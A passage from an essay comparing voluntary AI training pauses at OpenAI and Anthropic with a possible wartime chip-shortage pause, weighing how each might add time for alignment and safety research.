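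Unlike the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, a wartime pause would end when chips arrived, whether or not anyone had made progress on alignment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving companies "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. OpenAI restarted its largest run after it had put new requirements in place, and Anthropic says it will extend its November delay if its security is not good enough by January. Staff at both companies could therefore return to their usual work sooner by finishing the safety work.

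A company that chooses to hold back a large training run can also free chips for other work, and OpenAI used many to attack its own defenses. In a shortage, those chips would already be in use.

Companies could adopt rules that work in either case. Anthropic now plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models, though alignment and security research is exempt. During a war, a longer wait would let alignment researchers use the newest model for a time without competing with capabilities teams for it. But Anthropic calls its rule an experiment, and it might not last into a war.

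The main advantage of a forced pause is its length. Companies keep their own pauses short because rivals may not stop, while a war could slow everyone for years. Moving 150 people to safety work for six weeks adds about 17 person-years, while moving 10 people for two years adds 20. A shortage could therefore help alignment even if companies gave it little extra attention, provided the researchers stayed in their jobs. They might not stay even in peacetime. By the time of OpenAI's August pause, its head of safety systems and several other senior people who had worked on safety had recently left.
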